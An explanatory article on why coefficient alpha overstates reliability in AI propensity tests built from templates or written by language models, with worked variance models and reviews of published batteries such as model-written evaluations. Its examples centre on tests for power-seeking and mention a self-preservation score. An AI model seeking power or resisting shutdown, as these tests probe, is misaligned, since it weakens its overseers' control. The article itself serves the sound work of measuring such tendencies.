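# Inflated internal consistency in AI propensity tests made from templates or written by language models

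## What do alpha and local independence mean for AI models?

Internal consistency is how closely a test's items agree with one another across respondents. Psychologists have long treated it as evidence that a questionnaire measures something, and AI researchers now report it for tests of how models tend to behave. Many of these tests contain hundreds of items that a language model wrote from a few patterns. Such items may agree because they measure the same disposition or because they resemble one another.

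Suppose researchers write five scenarios for a test of power-seeking and have a language model turn each into twenty variants, making 100 items. In one scenario, an assistant that looks after a company's servers could grant itself wider access. The researchers give the items to a set of AI models and report a coefficient alpha of .96, which is excellent by the usual conventions of psychology.

The example is invented, but its features are common. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released 8,376 three-option items covering 28 propensities. GPT-4o wrote them from two fixed prompts, with ten contexts for each propensity.

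### Propensities have no answer key

An item is any question, statement or scenario whose response is scored. A propensity is what an AI model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to evaluate a propensity, in which researchers collect prompts designed to bring out the tendency and report how often it appears.

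Researchers can check a model's answer to an arithmetic item against the correct answer, but they have no record of how power-seeking a model really is to check a power-seeking score against. They can still check the items. Romero and colleagues had a second model rate each finished item. For 83% of items, its ratings were within one level of the first model's stored labels at both ends of the scale interval. As they point out, this tests the labels and does not estimate any system's propensity.

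According to *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023), psychologists reason that either a person answers at random or the relationships between their answers point to some stable construct. High agreement among items does rule out random answering, but it doesn't show what is stable.

### Coefficient alpha

Alpha compares the spread of the total scores with the spread of the single items. Let k be the number of items, s²ᵢ the variance of item i across respondents, and s²ₓ the variance of the respondents' totals. Then

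α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σs²ᵢ / s²ₓ)

If the items have nothing to do with one another, the variance of the totals is simply the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If they rise and fall together, high scores pile up in the same respondents, the totals spread out, and alpha moves towards 1. The standardised form, for items rescaled to equal variance, needs only r, the average correlation between pairs of items:

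α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Suppose five models answer three items, each scored from 1 (avoids power) to 5 (seeks it).

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Each item has a variance of 2.5, so the three variances sum to 7.5, and the totals have a variance of 16.5. Alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 7.5/16.5), or .82. The correlations are .6 between items 1 and 2, .7 between 1 and 3, and .5 between 2 and 3. Their average is .6, so the standardised form of alpha is 1.8 / 2.2, also .82. The two forms give the same value because the items have equal variances.

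The power-seeking test has a high alpha largely because it is long. By the standardised formula, 100 items reach an alpha of .96 even if they agree rather weakly, with an average correlation of only .19. Ten items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of .71.

Alpha is meant to estimate reliability, the share of variance in total scores that reflects real differences between respondents rather than error. It equals reliability when all the items depend on a single underlying quantity (the factor), they depend on it equally strongly (they have equal loadings), and their errors, the parts of the responses that the factor does not explain, are uncorrelated.

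*Latent structure and reliability* (Novak and Rebernjak, 2023), a large simulation study of reliability coefficients, reviews what happens to alpha when the conditions fail. If only the equal-loadings condition fails, alpha is too low, which is why textbooks call it a lower bound. Extra factors mostly lower it too. Correlated errors can bias it in either direction, and positive correlations, which one would expect among twenty variants of one scenario, make it too high.

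"Too low" here refers to the reliability of the total, whether or not the items measure the same thing. If a test has ten items on power-seeking and ten on wordiness, with correlations of .5 within each group and zero between the groups, alpha for all twenty is .86. The total is quite reliable, but it adds up two unrelated tendencies, and readers can't tell that from alpha alone.

### Local independence

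The requirement of uncorrelated errors is one form of a broader assumption. Write θ for a respondent's level on the disposition and x₁ to xₖ for its responses. Local independence holds when

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ) × … × P(xₖ | θ)

Local independence assumes that, among models with the same θ, knowing a model's response to one item doesn't help predict its response to another. Responses can still correlate strongly across the whole set of models, because models differ in θ.

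Suppose that, among models with the same level of power-seeking (θ), 30% choose the power-seeking option in one server scenario and 30% choose it in another. If the two items are locally independent, 9% of the models choose it in both. If 20% do, the items are locally dependent because they share something besides θ, perhaps a reaction to questions about servers. Novak and Rebernjak list some common sources of local dependence: groups of items attached to different stimulus materials, the arrangement of the items, and temporary states of the respondent.

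Anyone who estimates θ by multiplying item probabilities relies on this assumption, whether or not they state it. In the model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, each item has an interval of propensity levels within which an AI system should succeed on it. The estimate of θ is the value that maximises the sum of log-probabilities over all items. That sum is the logarithm of the product above, so it treats each item as independent evidence. If twenty variants of a scenario always drew the same response, they would provide only as much information as one item, but the calculated standard error would shrink by a factor of the square root of twenty, or about 4.5.

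### Factor analysis and omega

Factor analysis uses the correlations between items to find a smaller number of factors that could have produced them. With a single factor F and standardised scores, the model for item i is xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ, where λᵢ is the loading and eᵢ the error, and it predicts that the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. In the three-item example, loadings of .92, .65 and .76 reproduce the correlations of .6, .7 and .5. This match is little evidence for a single factor, since three loadings can nearly always reproduce three positive correlations. With more items, the products may not match the correlations, and the analyst then adds factors or allows some errors to correlate. A factor found this way summarises the variation that items share, which can come from similar wording as well as from a disposition.

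Omega is a reliability coefficient calculated from the loadings. With vᵢ for the variance of an item's error,

ω = (Σλᵢ)² / ((Σλᵢ)² + Σvᵢ)

Omega in the example is .83, slightly above alpha, because the loadings are unequal. Novak and Rebernjak note that alpha is the special case of omega in which one factor holds and all loadings are equal. For this reason, Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, prefers omega for language models. Switching to omega does not solve the problem of correlated errors, though, because the loadings in a one-factor model absorb much of what the items share, whatever its source. Omega hierarchical is stricter. It counts only the share of total-score variance due to the one factor common to all items and excludes factors specific to groups of items.

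### When the respondents are AI models

A respondent is the unit whose scores vary in the analysis. In psychology it is nearly always a person. With AI models, the researcher has to choose what counts as a respondent, and the choice affects alpha, which is calculated entirely from differences between respondents. If the five models in the table had all scored 5 on every item, every variance would be zero and alpha would be undefined, even if all five consistently sought power.

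The most direct counterpart to a sample of people is a sample of different models. Alpha then reflects whether the items put the models in roughly the same order. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an evaluation of alignment-related behaviour, scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, found an alpha of .978 and concluded that the behaviours reliably measure a common construct. The models' scores on the general factor correlated .72 with capability among the 19 models for which the comparison was possible, so part of the agreement between behaviours may come from stronger models doing better on nearly all of them. Alpha was this high even though self-preservation correlated negatively with several of the other behaviours.

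A second approach gives one model many persona prompts, which are short descriptions of a character to play. The review *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as treating the model as a population. Alpha then reflects how much the item scores rise and fall together as the prompt changes. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) reports alphas from early work on two Google models. They were above .90 for Flan-PaLM 62B, which had been trained to follow instructions, and between −.55 and .67 for PaLM 62B, which had not. Alpha is negative when the covariances between items sum to less than zero. This can happen when a model agrees with every statement but agrees more strongly under some prompts than others, because stronger agreement raises scores on ordinary items and lowers them on reverse-scored ones.

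Persona prompts also let the researcher decide how much the respondents differ. Suppose that on each item the error variance is 4 and the variance of the disposition across mild personas is 1. The items then correlate .20, and ten of them have an alpha of .71. If stronger personas triple the standard deviation of the disposition, its variance rises to 9, the correlation to .69 and alpha to .96, even though the items and the model are the same. A high alpha from personas is decent evidence that a model can play a character consistently across a questionnaire, but weaker evidence about how the model behaves when nobody has assigned it a character.

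*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of creating variation within a model. One used persona prompts, and the other used every combination of three temperatures, three random seeds and three versions of the system prompt. Across 11 models, personas made self-reports more consistent across conversations, but the models' behaviour in separate conversations still did not match those self-reports.

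Test theorists have long known that alpha depends on the sample, and a recent study of language models demonstrates this in an unusual way. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 language models, acting as simulated survey respondents, with a statistical baseline that used no language model. The baseline beat all 37 on the measures driven by the sample. The paper concludes that alpha measures the instrument, and the dependencies among its items in a given sample, more than it measures the respondent.

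### Repeated runs of one model

The easiest way to get a population of respondents is to test one model many times. Researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, above zero. They then give the model the 100 items 500 times and record each run as a row in a spreadsheet. Every row comes from the same trained network under the same prompt, so the rows differ almost entirely because of random sampling.

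The alpha calculated from those rows depends on how the researcher administers the test. If the researcher asks each item in a fresh conversation, the responses within a row are unconnected, and one could shuffle every column separately without losing information. The expected covariance between items is zero, so alpha will be around zero even for a model that picks the power-seeking option nine times out of ten on every item. If the model answers all 100 items in one conversation, it can see its earlier answers, and a chance choice near the beginning can influence the rest. Alpha may then be high, and Lin warns that unusually high consistency can mean that the model is maintaining a coherent narrative instead of responding to each item separately. Researchers can learn little from either value about how strong the disposition is.

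Pooling runs from several models hides the problem, because the runs can look like separate respondents. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 300 items to 25 models 30 times each, but did not count the 750 runs as 750 respondents. The factor analysis used half of the runs at a time and weighted each run by 1/15, so each model counted once and the effective sample size was 25. A second analysis used the models' average scores, which removed the variation between runs, and found nearly the same factors.

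One of the resulting scales, Boldness, has ten items and an alpha of .930 across models. The standard 95% interval for that alpha is about .88 to .96 with 25 respondents, but would be about .92 to .94 with 750 supposed respondents. Even the wider interval is too narrow, because its calculation assumes the 25 models are unrelated, and several of them come from the same developer.

Lin calls the mistake pseudoreplication, a term from experimental biology for counting repeated measurements of one subject as several subjects. To avoid it, he distinguishes the unit of observation (one response to one item in one session), the experimental unit (the smallest thing sampled independently) and the unit of analysis (the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion). In a comparison of models, the experimental unit is the model. A run can be the unit in a study of how much one model's score varies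 from run to run, but such a study measures test-retest reliability. Contreras found that this reliability was very high, with scores from different runs correlating at .965 or above, but the same scales correlated only .09 on average with human ratings of what the models did.

Repeating a test averages out sampling noise and gives a more exact score for each model, but it cannot average out anything the model does the same way every time. If a model has a habitual reaction to the server scenario, apart from its general level of power-seeking, that reaction recurs across runs and in all twenty variants. With one model and one scenario, the general level of power-seeking and the reaction are both fixed, so even a thousand runs can estimate only their sum.

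## How does a shared template raise coefficient alpha?

When a test uses five scenarios instead of one, a model's general level of power-seeking can vary separately from its reaction to any single scenario. Both still add to the agreement between items that alpha measures. A small variance model shows how much of a high alpha can come from reactions to the scenarios.

### The variance model

A template is a fixed frame, such as a stem, a setting or an answer format, from which a researcher or a language model makes several items. The server scenario with its twenty variants is one. Give every item score a variance of 1 and split it into three uncorrelated parts: the respondent's level on the disposition (D), its reaction to the template (T) and error (e). For respondent p and item i from template t,

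xₚᵢ = √a Dₚ + √b Tₚₜ + √(1 − a − b) eₚᵢ

D, T and e each have a variance of 1, so a is the share of item variance due to the disposition and b is the share due to the reaction to the template. In the model, a respondent's reactions to different templates are unrelated.

Psychometricians use nearly the same model for testlets, which are groups of items that share a template or a stimulus such as a reading passage. In *Application of the Bi-Factor Multidimensional Item Response Theory Model to Testlet-Based Tests*, DeMars (2006) examines a version in which each response depends on a primary trait and on one secondary trait specific to the testlet, which might be knowledge of the passage's subject or interest in it. She treats the secondary trait as a nuisance because it does not generalise to other contexts.

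Two items from the same template have both D and T in common, so they correlate a + b. Two items from different templates have only D in common and correlate a. Suppose there are m templates with n items each, making k = mn items. Every item then has n − 1 partners from its own template and k − n from the others, and the average correlation is

r = a + b (n − 1) / (k − 1)

Putting r into the standardised formula for alpha gives its exact value here.

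The variance of the total score comes from the same three parts. The disposition adds to all k items at once and contributes k²a. Each template reaction adds to n items and contributes n²b, which makes mn²b, or knb, for all the templates together. The errors are unrelated and contribute only k(1 − a − b). Dividing everything by k² gives the disposition's share of total-score variance:

share = a / (a + b/m + (1 − a − b)/k)

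This share is also the squared correlation between the total score and the disposition.

### Five templates of twenty items

If a = .10 and b = .40 in the power-seeking test, each item correlates .50 with the 19 others from its template and .10 with the remaining 80. The average correlation is then .177, and alpha is .96. These values of a and b are assumptions, chosen to show what can happen when models react strongly to particular scenarios.

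| Source | Variance in the total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | 1,000 | 54% |
| Reactions to the five templates | 800 | 43% |
| Error | 50 | 3% |

Alpha correctly indicates that the total contains little error, but only about half of the total's variance comes from power-seeking, and the total correlates .74 with that disposition. In single items, the template reaction accounts for four times as much variance as the disposition. Its share is smaller in the total because a model that reacts strongly to servers may react weakly to budgets, so the five reactions partly cancel.

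A test in which all 4,950 pairs of items correlate .177 because of power-seeking alone also has an alpha of .96, but power-seeking accounts for 96% of its total-score variance. As Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) explain in *Part II*, alpha is the same for both tests because it depends on the average covariance between items, whereas the information about the number of dimensions is in how the covariances are distributed around that average.

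*An Information Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis* (Li, 2009) compares testlets to the clusters in a survey sample. Interviewing twenty people in each of five villages usually gives less information about a country than interviewing 100 people chosen independently, and the design effect measures the loss. Among models with the same level of power-seeking, the average score over the 100 items has a variance of .085, compared with .009 if the items were locally independent. The design effect is the ratio of these variances, 9.4, so the 100 items give about as much information as eleven independent ones. A standard error that assumed local independence would be about a third of the correct size.

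### Alpha without a common disposition

Suppose the five templates have no disposition in common, so that how a model handles servers is unrelated to how it handles budgets, hiring or anything else in the test. Then a = 0, b stays at .40, and error makes up the other 60% of each item's variance. Items from different templates no longer correlate, so the average correlation falls to .077. With 100 items, that still gives an alpha of .89.

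Template reactions now account for 93% of the variance in the total score, and power-seeking accounts for none. Many researchers would still accept an alpha of .89 without investigating further.

Sijtsma and Pfadt give a deliberately silly example of a total of shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. Its alpha would be about zero because the three measures hardly correlate, even though each is highly repeatable. But if somebody measured each one with twenty instruments that correlated .40 with one another, alpha for the sixty scores would be about .90, although the total would make no more sense than before.

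The high value comes from calculating alpha over items. If the researcher instead calculates it over the five template totals, each the sum of twenty items, alpha is zero when a = 0 and .54, the disposition's share, in the original example. Ordinary questionnaires show a similar gap. According to *On the Inappropriateness of Using Items to Calculate Total Scale Score Reliability*, alpha for the total of a multidimensional inventory is often larger when calculated from items than from subscales, and the two values often differ substantially.

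### More items from the same templates

The obvious way to improve a test is to lengthen it, since a language model can write another thousand variants in an afternoon. This table changes only the number of items per template, and keeps the five templates and the original values of a and b.

| Items per template | Total items | Alpha | Disposition's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | .36 | 36% |
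| 5 | 25 | .83 | 50% |
| 20 | 100 | .96 | 54% |
| 100 | 500 | .99 | 55% |

When each template supplies one item, alpha equals the disposition's share, because no two items have a template in common. The two differ once templates supply several items. Adding variants can bring alpha arbitrarily close to 1, but the disposition's share cannot exceed .10 / (.10 + .40/5), or .556. The extra variants average out the error but leave the same five template reactions in the total.

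Spreading the same 100 items over twenty templates of five raises the disposition's share to 80% but lowers alpha slightly, to .93. With 100 templates of one item each, both are .92. A researcher who chose among the three tests by alpha would therefore pick the one that measures power-seeking worst.

### Average effects and template variance

Templates often change how models respond on average, but that alone does not create dependence. If the server scenario raises every model's score by one point, the variances, covariances and alpha stay the same. Only differences in how respondents react to the template, called the template variance, contribute to b.

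Suppose four models choose the power-seeking option at the following rates, in per cent. Template P raises every model's rate by 15 points. Template Q raises two rates by 15 points and lowers the other two by the same amount.

| Model | Usual rate | Template P | Template Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 25 |
| D | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| Average | 35 | 50 | 35 |

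Template P distorts estimates of how often models seek power, moving the answer from 35% to 50%, but it doesn't raise alpha. Template Q does raise alpha, though a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the problem. Twenty items made from Q would all raise the scores of the same models and lower those of the same others, so the items would correlate with one another. Items made from P would not share such a pattern.

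The testlet models that DeMars compares separate these two effects. One parameter is an item's difficulty, which is the same for everybody. Another is a testlet's effect on a particular person, and the variance of this effect across people measures the strength of the dependence. As an example of a person-specific effect, Li describes students who know more about a passage's subject than others of the same general ability. A passage that is equally hard for all students would lower their scores without creating any dependence.

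A template that shifts every model's score equally leaves alpha unchanged only if the scores don't hit the floor or ceiling of the scale. If a template pushes nearly all models to the top of a five-point scale, it also shrinks the differences between them, which changes the variances and correlations that alpha depends on.

### Does the template reaction count as error?

Test theorists disagree about whether alpha is wrong in cases like these. Sijtsma and Pfadt reject the claim that alpha can exceed reliability when errors correlate, which they find in Green and Hershberger (2000) and several later papers. In their view, the claim depends on changing the meaning of reliability partway through the argument.

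In classical test theory, a respondent's true score is its average score over imagined independent repetitions of the same test under the same conditions. The true score therefore includes everything that recurs, whether or not the researcher meant to measure it. A model's reaction to the server scenario recurs each time the model takes the test, so it is part of the true score. In the main example, true-score variance is 1,000 + 800 out of a total variance of 1,850, which gives a reliability of .97. Alpha is slightly lower, at .96, as the theory requires.

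Researchers who work with factor models usually want to know how much of the total comes from the disposition alone, so they count reactions to the template as error. These errors correlate within templates, and alpha is still .96, far above the 54% that comes from the disposition. Both groups of researchers agree on every number in the table, and Sijtsma and Pfadt regard both definitions as legitimate.

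The choice between .97 and .54 should depend on what the researcher wants to claim. The .97 is the relevant figure for whether the same 100 items would put the same models in the same order next week. A claim that some models are more power-seeking than others is normally meant to hold for situations outside the test, so the relevant figure is .54. Novak and Rebernjak make a related distinction between dimensions that a test measures on purpose, which they call fixed, and dependence from things like shared stimulus material, which they call random. Another team building a power-seeking test would have to keep the disposition but could replace the servers with something else.

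Some correlated errors make alpha too high even by the classical definition. For example, a choice the model happens to make early in a conversation can influence its later answers. If the disposition accounts for 10% of each item's variance and this influence accounts for another 10%, all items correlate .20, and alpha for 100 items is again .96. The chance influence would be different in a new conversation, so the totals from two conversations would correlate only .48. Reactions to the template, by contrast, recur on a retest, so a high retest correlation is not evidence against them.

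### Evidence from tests for people

Testing organisations met this problem long before language models, chiefly in reading tests, where several questions share one passage. In *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991) calculated the reliability of two reading comprehension tests, each made of four testlets (a passage and its questions), with and without accounting for which questions shared a passage. The traditional coefficients, which ignore the shared passages, substantially overestimated reliability.

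Later results show how the size of the error varies. DeMars simulated 2,000 test-takers whose answers depended on a general ability and on testlets of five items, and repeated the simulation 100 times. Because she knew the simulated test-takers' true abilities, she could compare the reliability estimated from a model that ignored the testlets with the squared correlation between estimated and true ability. She also analysed 5,000 students' answers to each of two tests from PISA 2000, an international study of school performance. These students' true abilities were unknown, so she could only compare that model with models that allowed for the testlets.

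| Test | Reliability with testlets ignored | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 25 items | .83 | .78 (true) |
| Simulated, 50 items | .90 | .86 (true) |
| PISA mathematics, 15 items | .80 | .75 (estimated) |
| PISA reading, 40 items | .89 | .87 (estimated) |

These coefficients come from item response theory, which models the probability of each answer, so they are not alphas. Like alpha, though, they assume local independence, and they come out too high when items from a shared template violate it.

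These gaps are small compared with the one between .96 and .54, partly because the testlets were shorter and their effects weaker. The 40 reading items came from 14 testlets, none with more than five items. In the simulation, a testlet contributed on average about half as much variance to an item as the general ability did, whereas in the invented power-seeking test a template contributes four times as much as the disposition. The variance model also gives a small gap under conditions like those of a school test. With ten testlets of four items each, a = .20 and b = .10, alpha is .91 and the disposition's share is 88%. Li notes that earlier studies found that the bias grows with both the length of the testlets and the strength of their effects.

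Long testlets are less common in tests for people, but they exist. Baghaei (2008), in *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures*, gave 160 people a C-test, in which they restored the missing second halves of words. The test had 100 gaps in four passages, which is close to the layout of the power-seeking test. He analysed the answers first with each gap as an item, then with each passage as an item. The estimated abilities spread over 5.3 units in the first analysis and 4.5 in the second. With a hypothetical pass mark, four people who passed under the first analysis failed under the second.

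Modelling the dependence hardly changed the order of the test-takers and did little to improve the scores. The relationship between Baghaei's two sets of scores was almost a straight line, and in the PISA data DeMars found correlations of at least .99 between the ability estimates from different models. Modelling the dependence mainly changed how precise the scores appeared to be. The same would hold for a battery with equally large templates, because the total is the same sum regardless of its estimated reliability. However, the corrected analysis still has only the same few passages or scenarios to work with, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds.

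Exam boards have sometimes accepted a lower coefficient to get better questions. The 1994 version of the SAT, an American university admissions test, put much more weight on questions about reading passages. *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?* (1996) discusses what a resulting fall in reliability might mean.

Simulations of alpha itself have mostly used weakly correlated errors. Novak and Rebernjak kept the correlations between −.15 and .15. They considered larger values unnecessary in their main design because researchers are supposed to find a factor model that fits before estimating reliability. In the power-seeking test, the errors of two items from the same template correlate .44 once power-seeking is held fixed. If someone reports alpha for such a test without first fitting a model, the error correlations are well outside the range that Novak and Rebernjak studied.

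### When dependence lowers alpha

Dependence between items can also lower alpha. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, can have this effect in a test with reverse-scored items, such as one with five statements that express a wish for power and five reverse-scored statements that reject it.

Suppose a test has ten items, five worded in each direction. The disposition accounts for 20% of each item's variance and acquiescence for 30%. Two items worded in the same direction then correlate .50, and two worded in opposite directions correlate −.10 after reverse-scoring. The average correlation is .167, which gives an alpha of .67. This understates how well the total score measures the disposition. Acquiescence cancels out when the two halves are added, so the disposition accounts for 80% of the total's variance.

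If all ten statements pointed the same way, alpha would be .91, but the disposition would account for only 36% of the variance in scores. Reversing half of the statements makes the test a better measure of the disposition but lowers alpha. If respondents did not differ in the disposition, alpha for the half-reversed test would be −.48.

The effect on alpha depends on which items correlate negatively. Twenty server items that all point the same way have no negative correlations, so shared reactions to them can only raise alpha. In a battery with both templates and reversed items, one effect can raise alpha while the other lowers it, so a moderate alpha doesn't show that either effect is small.

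### When one method touches every item

So far, each template has supplied only some of the items, so the template effect can be detected because items correlate .50 within templates and .10 between them. If a single template supplies all 100 items, every pair correlates a + b, or .50, and there is no such difference to detect. Alpha is then .99, but the disposition accounts for only 20% of the total's variance.

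A test with a = .50 and b = 0 would produce exactly the same correlations, and so would a test with a = 0 and b = .50. In all three cases, a one-factor model fits perfectly, with every loading at .71. This happens because D and T now enter every item score in the same combination, √a D + √b T, so no calculation from the item scores can separate them.

The single template can be a scenario, a three-option answer format, or the generator, which is the language model that writes the items together with its prompts and settings. Any source of shared variance in how items are written, presented or judged is a method factor, and it is battery-wide if it affects every item. Human tests have method factors too. Sijtsma and Pfadt mention the maze items in intelligence tests, which are meant to measure planning but also depend on hand-eye coordination and speed, so children who plan equally well can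 differ in their scores on every maze.

A battery-wide factor can also go undetected when items come from ordinary templates. In the main example, suppose half of the .10 that all items have in common comes from power-seeking and half from the way the generator phrases its answer options. The correlations don't change, so omega hierarchical, which includes only variance common to all items, is still .54, but power-seeking now accounts for 27% of the variance in total scores. The original figure of 54% was correct only because the model assumed that the templates were the sole source of unwanted agreement.

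More elaborate statistics do not solve this problem. *Misestimation of Reliability Using Coefficient Alpha and Structural Equation Modeling* added method factors to a simulation and found that both alpha and estimates from structural equation models, which represent factors and errors explicitly, could be substantially biased. If the method's influence relative to the disposition's varies across items, factor analysis may find two factors instead of one. But both would be patterns of correlation, so the analyst would need evidence from outside the battery to call one of them power-seeking and the other a habit of the generator. That evidence could come from items on the same disposition that were written in a different way.

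## Why do items written and answered by language models depend on one another?

Items can become dependent both when a model writes them and when other models answer them. Any feature that the writing process repeats, such as the setting of a scenario or the type of wrong answer offered, can act as a template and raise alpha if respondents differ in how they react to it. Even items with little wording in common can become dependent when models answer them, because a model may treat them all as the same kind of question.

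### From a rubric to a finished item

Romero and colleagues published examples of the rubrics, contexts and prompts for their battery of 28 propensities, so readers can follow an item through the whole process.

Experts first wrote a rubric for each propensity, which defines the propensity and describes seven levels from −3 to +3, with sample questions. For cooperativeness, −3 is an extreme refusal to work with others, 0 is cooperating when the task calls for it, and +3 is an extreme readiness to sacrifice one's own task for others. GPT-4o received the rubric whenever it wrote items, so the rubric's vocabulary and sample scenarios could influence all of them. For example, both the cooperativeness rubric and its prompts use "siloing", office language for keeping data and work to one's own department.

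GPT-4o also received one of ten contexts. The cooperativeness contexts include advertising, network defence, hiring and customer service. The contexts differ more in subject than in structure. For example, all ten risk aversion contexts cast the respondent as an AI agent, assistant or adviser that must choose between a safe option and a riskier one with more to gain. Cybersecurity and negotiation appear in both lists, so an unusual reaction to cybersecurity questions could affect a model's scores for both propensities.

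In the examples that Romero and colleagues printed, each side of the scale has its own version of the prompt. GPT-4o had to write three questions at a time, all in the same context and on the same side, as a "coherent progression" between mild and extreme. Each question gives the respondent a role and an objective and then describes a trade-off, and each answer option starts with "You could". Because GPT-4o wrote all three in one response, the first question was part of its input when it wrote the second, so it could easily reuse the company, the colleague or the phrasing.

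The sampling temperature was 0.5. A temperature of 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 squares the probability of each possible next word and rescales the results to sum to 1, which favours words that were already likely. Suppose a generator would set a scenario in a hospital with probability .5, in a warehouse with probability .3 and in a school with probability .2. Two separately written scenarios would share a setting 38% of the time. If the lower temperature acts on this choice directly, the probabilities become about .66, .24 and .11, and the settings match 50% of the time.

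All 8,376 items also share an answer format. One option always serves the objective stated in the question, another acts on the propensity instead, and the third is a different kind of mistake. A model that is good at following stated objectives will choose the option that serves them throughout, whatever the propensity. If an analyst counts those choices as correct answers, differences between models in following instructions will make all 28 banks of items correlate. The risk-aversion items also involve arithmetic, because they state probabilities and payoffs and the correct option is the one with the higher expected value.

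If the analyst instead scores every item in the direction of the propensity, following instructions lowers scores on the positive side and raises them on the negative side. This can lower alpha, as acquiescence can in a test with half its items reversed.

Fourteen of the banks have 420 items each. If the items in such a bank are spread evenly over the contexts, they share the following features.

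| Shared feature | Number of items that share it |
|---|---|
| One response from the generator | 3 |
| One context | 42 |
| One side of the scale and its version of the prompt | 210 |
| One rubric | 420 |
| Generator, temperature and answer format | 8,376 (all banks) |

Each item also has one of six demand labels, which give the range of propensity levels at which a respondent should choose the option that serves the objective. For example, an item meant to separate level +1 from level +2 has the label [−3, +1], because any respondent in that range should still put the objective first. With ten contexts and six labels for each propensity, the battery averages about five items per combination, ranging from seven in the largest banks to 0.8 in the smallest, conformity, which has 48 items.

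With ten contexts and the values of a and b from the power-seeking example, increasing the bank from 48 to 420 items would raise alpha from .88 to .99, but would raise the disposition's share only from 66% to 71%.

### What the check of the labels tested

The second rater of the finished items was GPT-5.1, a later model from the developer of GPT-4o. It received the rubric but not the stored label, and judged the range of levels at which the intended option was correct. Its range was within one level of the label at both ends for 83.2% of the items, but matched it exactly for only 30.5%.

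The labels make the figure of 83.2% easy to reach. Three of them start at −3 and end at 0, +1 or +2, and the other three are their mirror images. A rater that could tell only which group of three an item's label belonged to, and always gave the middle label of that group, would match 33.3% of the labels exactly and come within one level of all of them. GPT-5.1 did worse on both measures.

It could nevertheless distinguish some levels. It gave exactly the labelled range for 52.5% of items labelled [−3, +2], and came within one level for 71.8% of items labelled [−3, 0]. No range counts towards both figures, so they would add up to at most 100% if its answers didn't depend on the intended level. They add up to 124.3%. But it exactly matched fewer than 9% of the labels that stop at 0, because it tended to extend those ranges past 0.

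The check used no respondents, so there are no answers to correlate. GPT-5.1 also rated each item separately, so its ratings could not reflect that 41 other items are set in the same company.

Romero and colleagues did not apply one propensity's rubric to another propensity's items either, so it is unknown how many cooperativeness items would also pass as agreeableness items. The same rubric guided both the writing and the rating, so a flaw in it could affect both without lowering the agreement between them. When Romero and colleagues call the banks "internally consistent", they mean that the stored and rated ranges largely agree, not that respondents answer the items consistently.

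### Selecting items with a second model

Romero and colleagues kept every item, including those on which the two models disagreed. Many developers would discard such items, but filtering can make the remaining items more alike.

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) used a filter of this kind to make most of the 154 datasets in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. For 133 of them, they described a person or an AI system, such as an agreeable person, and had a language model write statements that this person or system would agree with but others would not, as well as statements that the person or system would disagree with. They sampled each statement separately at a temperature of 1.4, the highest they tried that did not produce garbled text.

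Perez and colleagues sampled 5,000 statements of each type. They used a preference model, which estimates which of two responses people would prefer, to score how likely each statement was to have the right label, and kept at most the top 500 of each type. To test a model, they put every statement into the same yes-or-no question, which asked whether the model would say it.

The high temperature made the candidates more varied, but the filter kept only the samples with the most certain labels, at most a tenth of the total, and so favoured statements that expressed a behaviour most plainly. Perez and colleagues noticed that it sometimes selected prototypical examples, which limited diversity. One of the crowdworkers who checked the psychopathy items remarked that many were obvious statements about caring for others or feeling no remorse, with little in between.

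For 16 further datasets on risks from advanced AI, Perez and colleagues wrote ten sample questions per behaviour and put five of them, chosen at random, in each prompt. Two prompts for the same behaviour shared 2.5 sample questions on average, and the chance that they shared none was 1 in 252. So although the questions were generated separately, nearly every pair on the same behaviour came from prompts that shared at least one sample question.

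Crowdworkers gave the 133 sets of statements an average relevance rating of 4.4 out of 5, and at least two of the three workers who saw an item agreed with its label 95.5% of the time. Some of the same workers complained about repetition, and one wrote that many items "felt like barely changed or reworded examples of others". Repetition would not lower the ratings, because a hundred rewordings of one good item would all earn high marks for relevance and correct labels.

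Perez and colleagues also mapped the statements by meaning. The statements about political conservatism formed clusters on abortion, healthcare, climate change and other subjects, although nobody had supplied a list of contexts. So a generator can create its own templates from a one-line description. Some clusters contained mostly statements with one label, although each dataset was balanced overall. In those clusters, a model's habit of answering yes would not cancel out, and an analyst could mistake it for a view on the subject.

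### Comparisons with human-written items

Crowdworkers had also written questions for the 16 advanced-risk behaviours. Perez and colleagues found that 97% of these had correct labels, compared with 93% of the model-written questions. Workers also noted that the model tended to be wordier and to build up a story before the question.

In 2024, other researchers re-examined these questions by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and style, and reducing the embeddings to two dimensions. For the power-seeking questions, a simple classifier using a straight line separated the human-written ones from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy. This surprised the researchers, who had trouble telling the two apart when they read individual questions.

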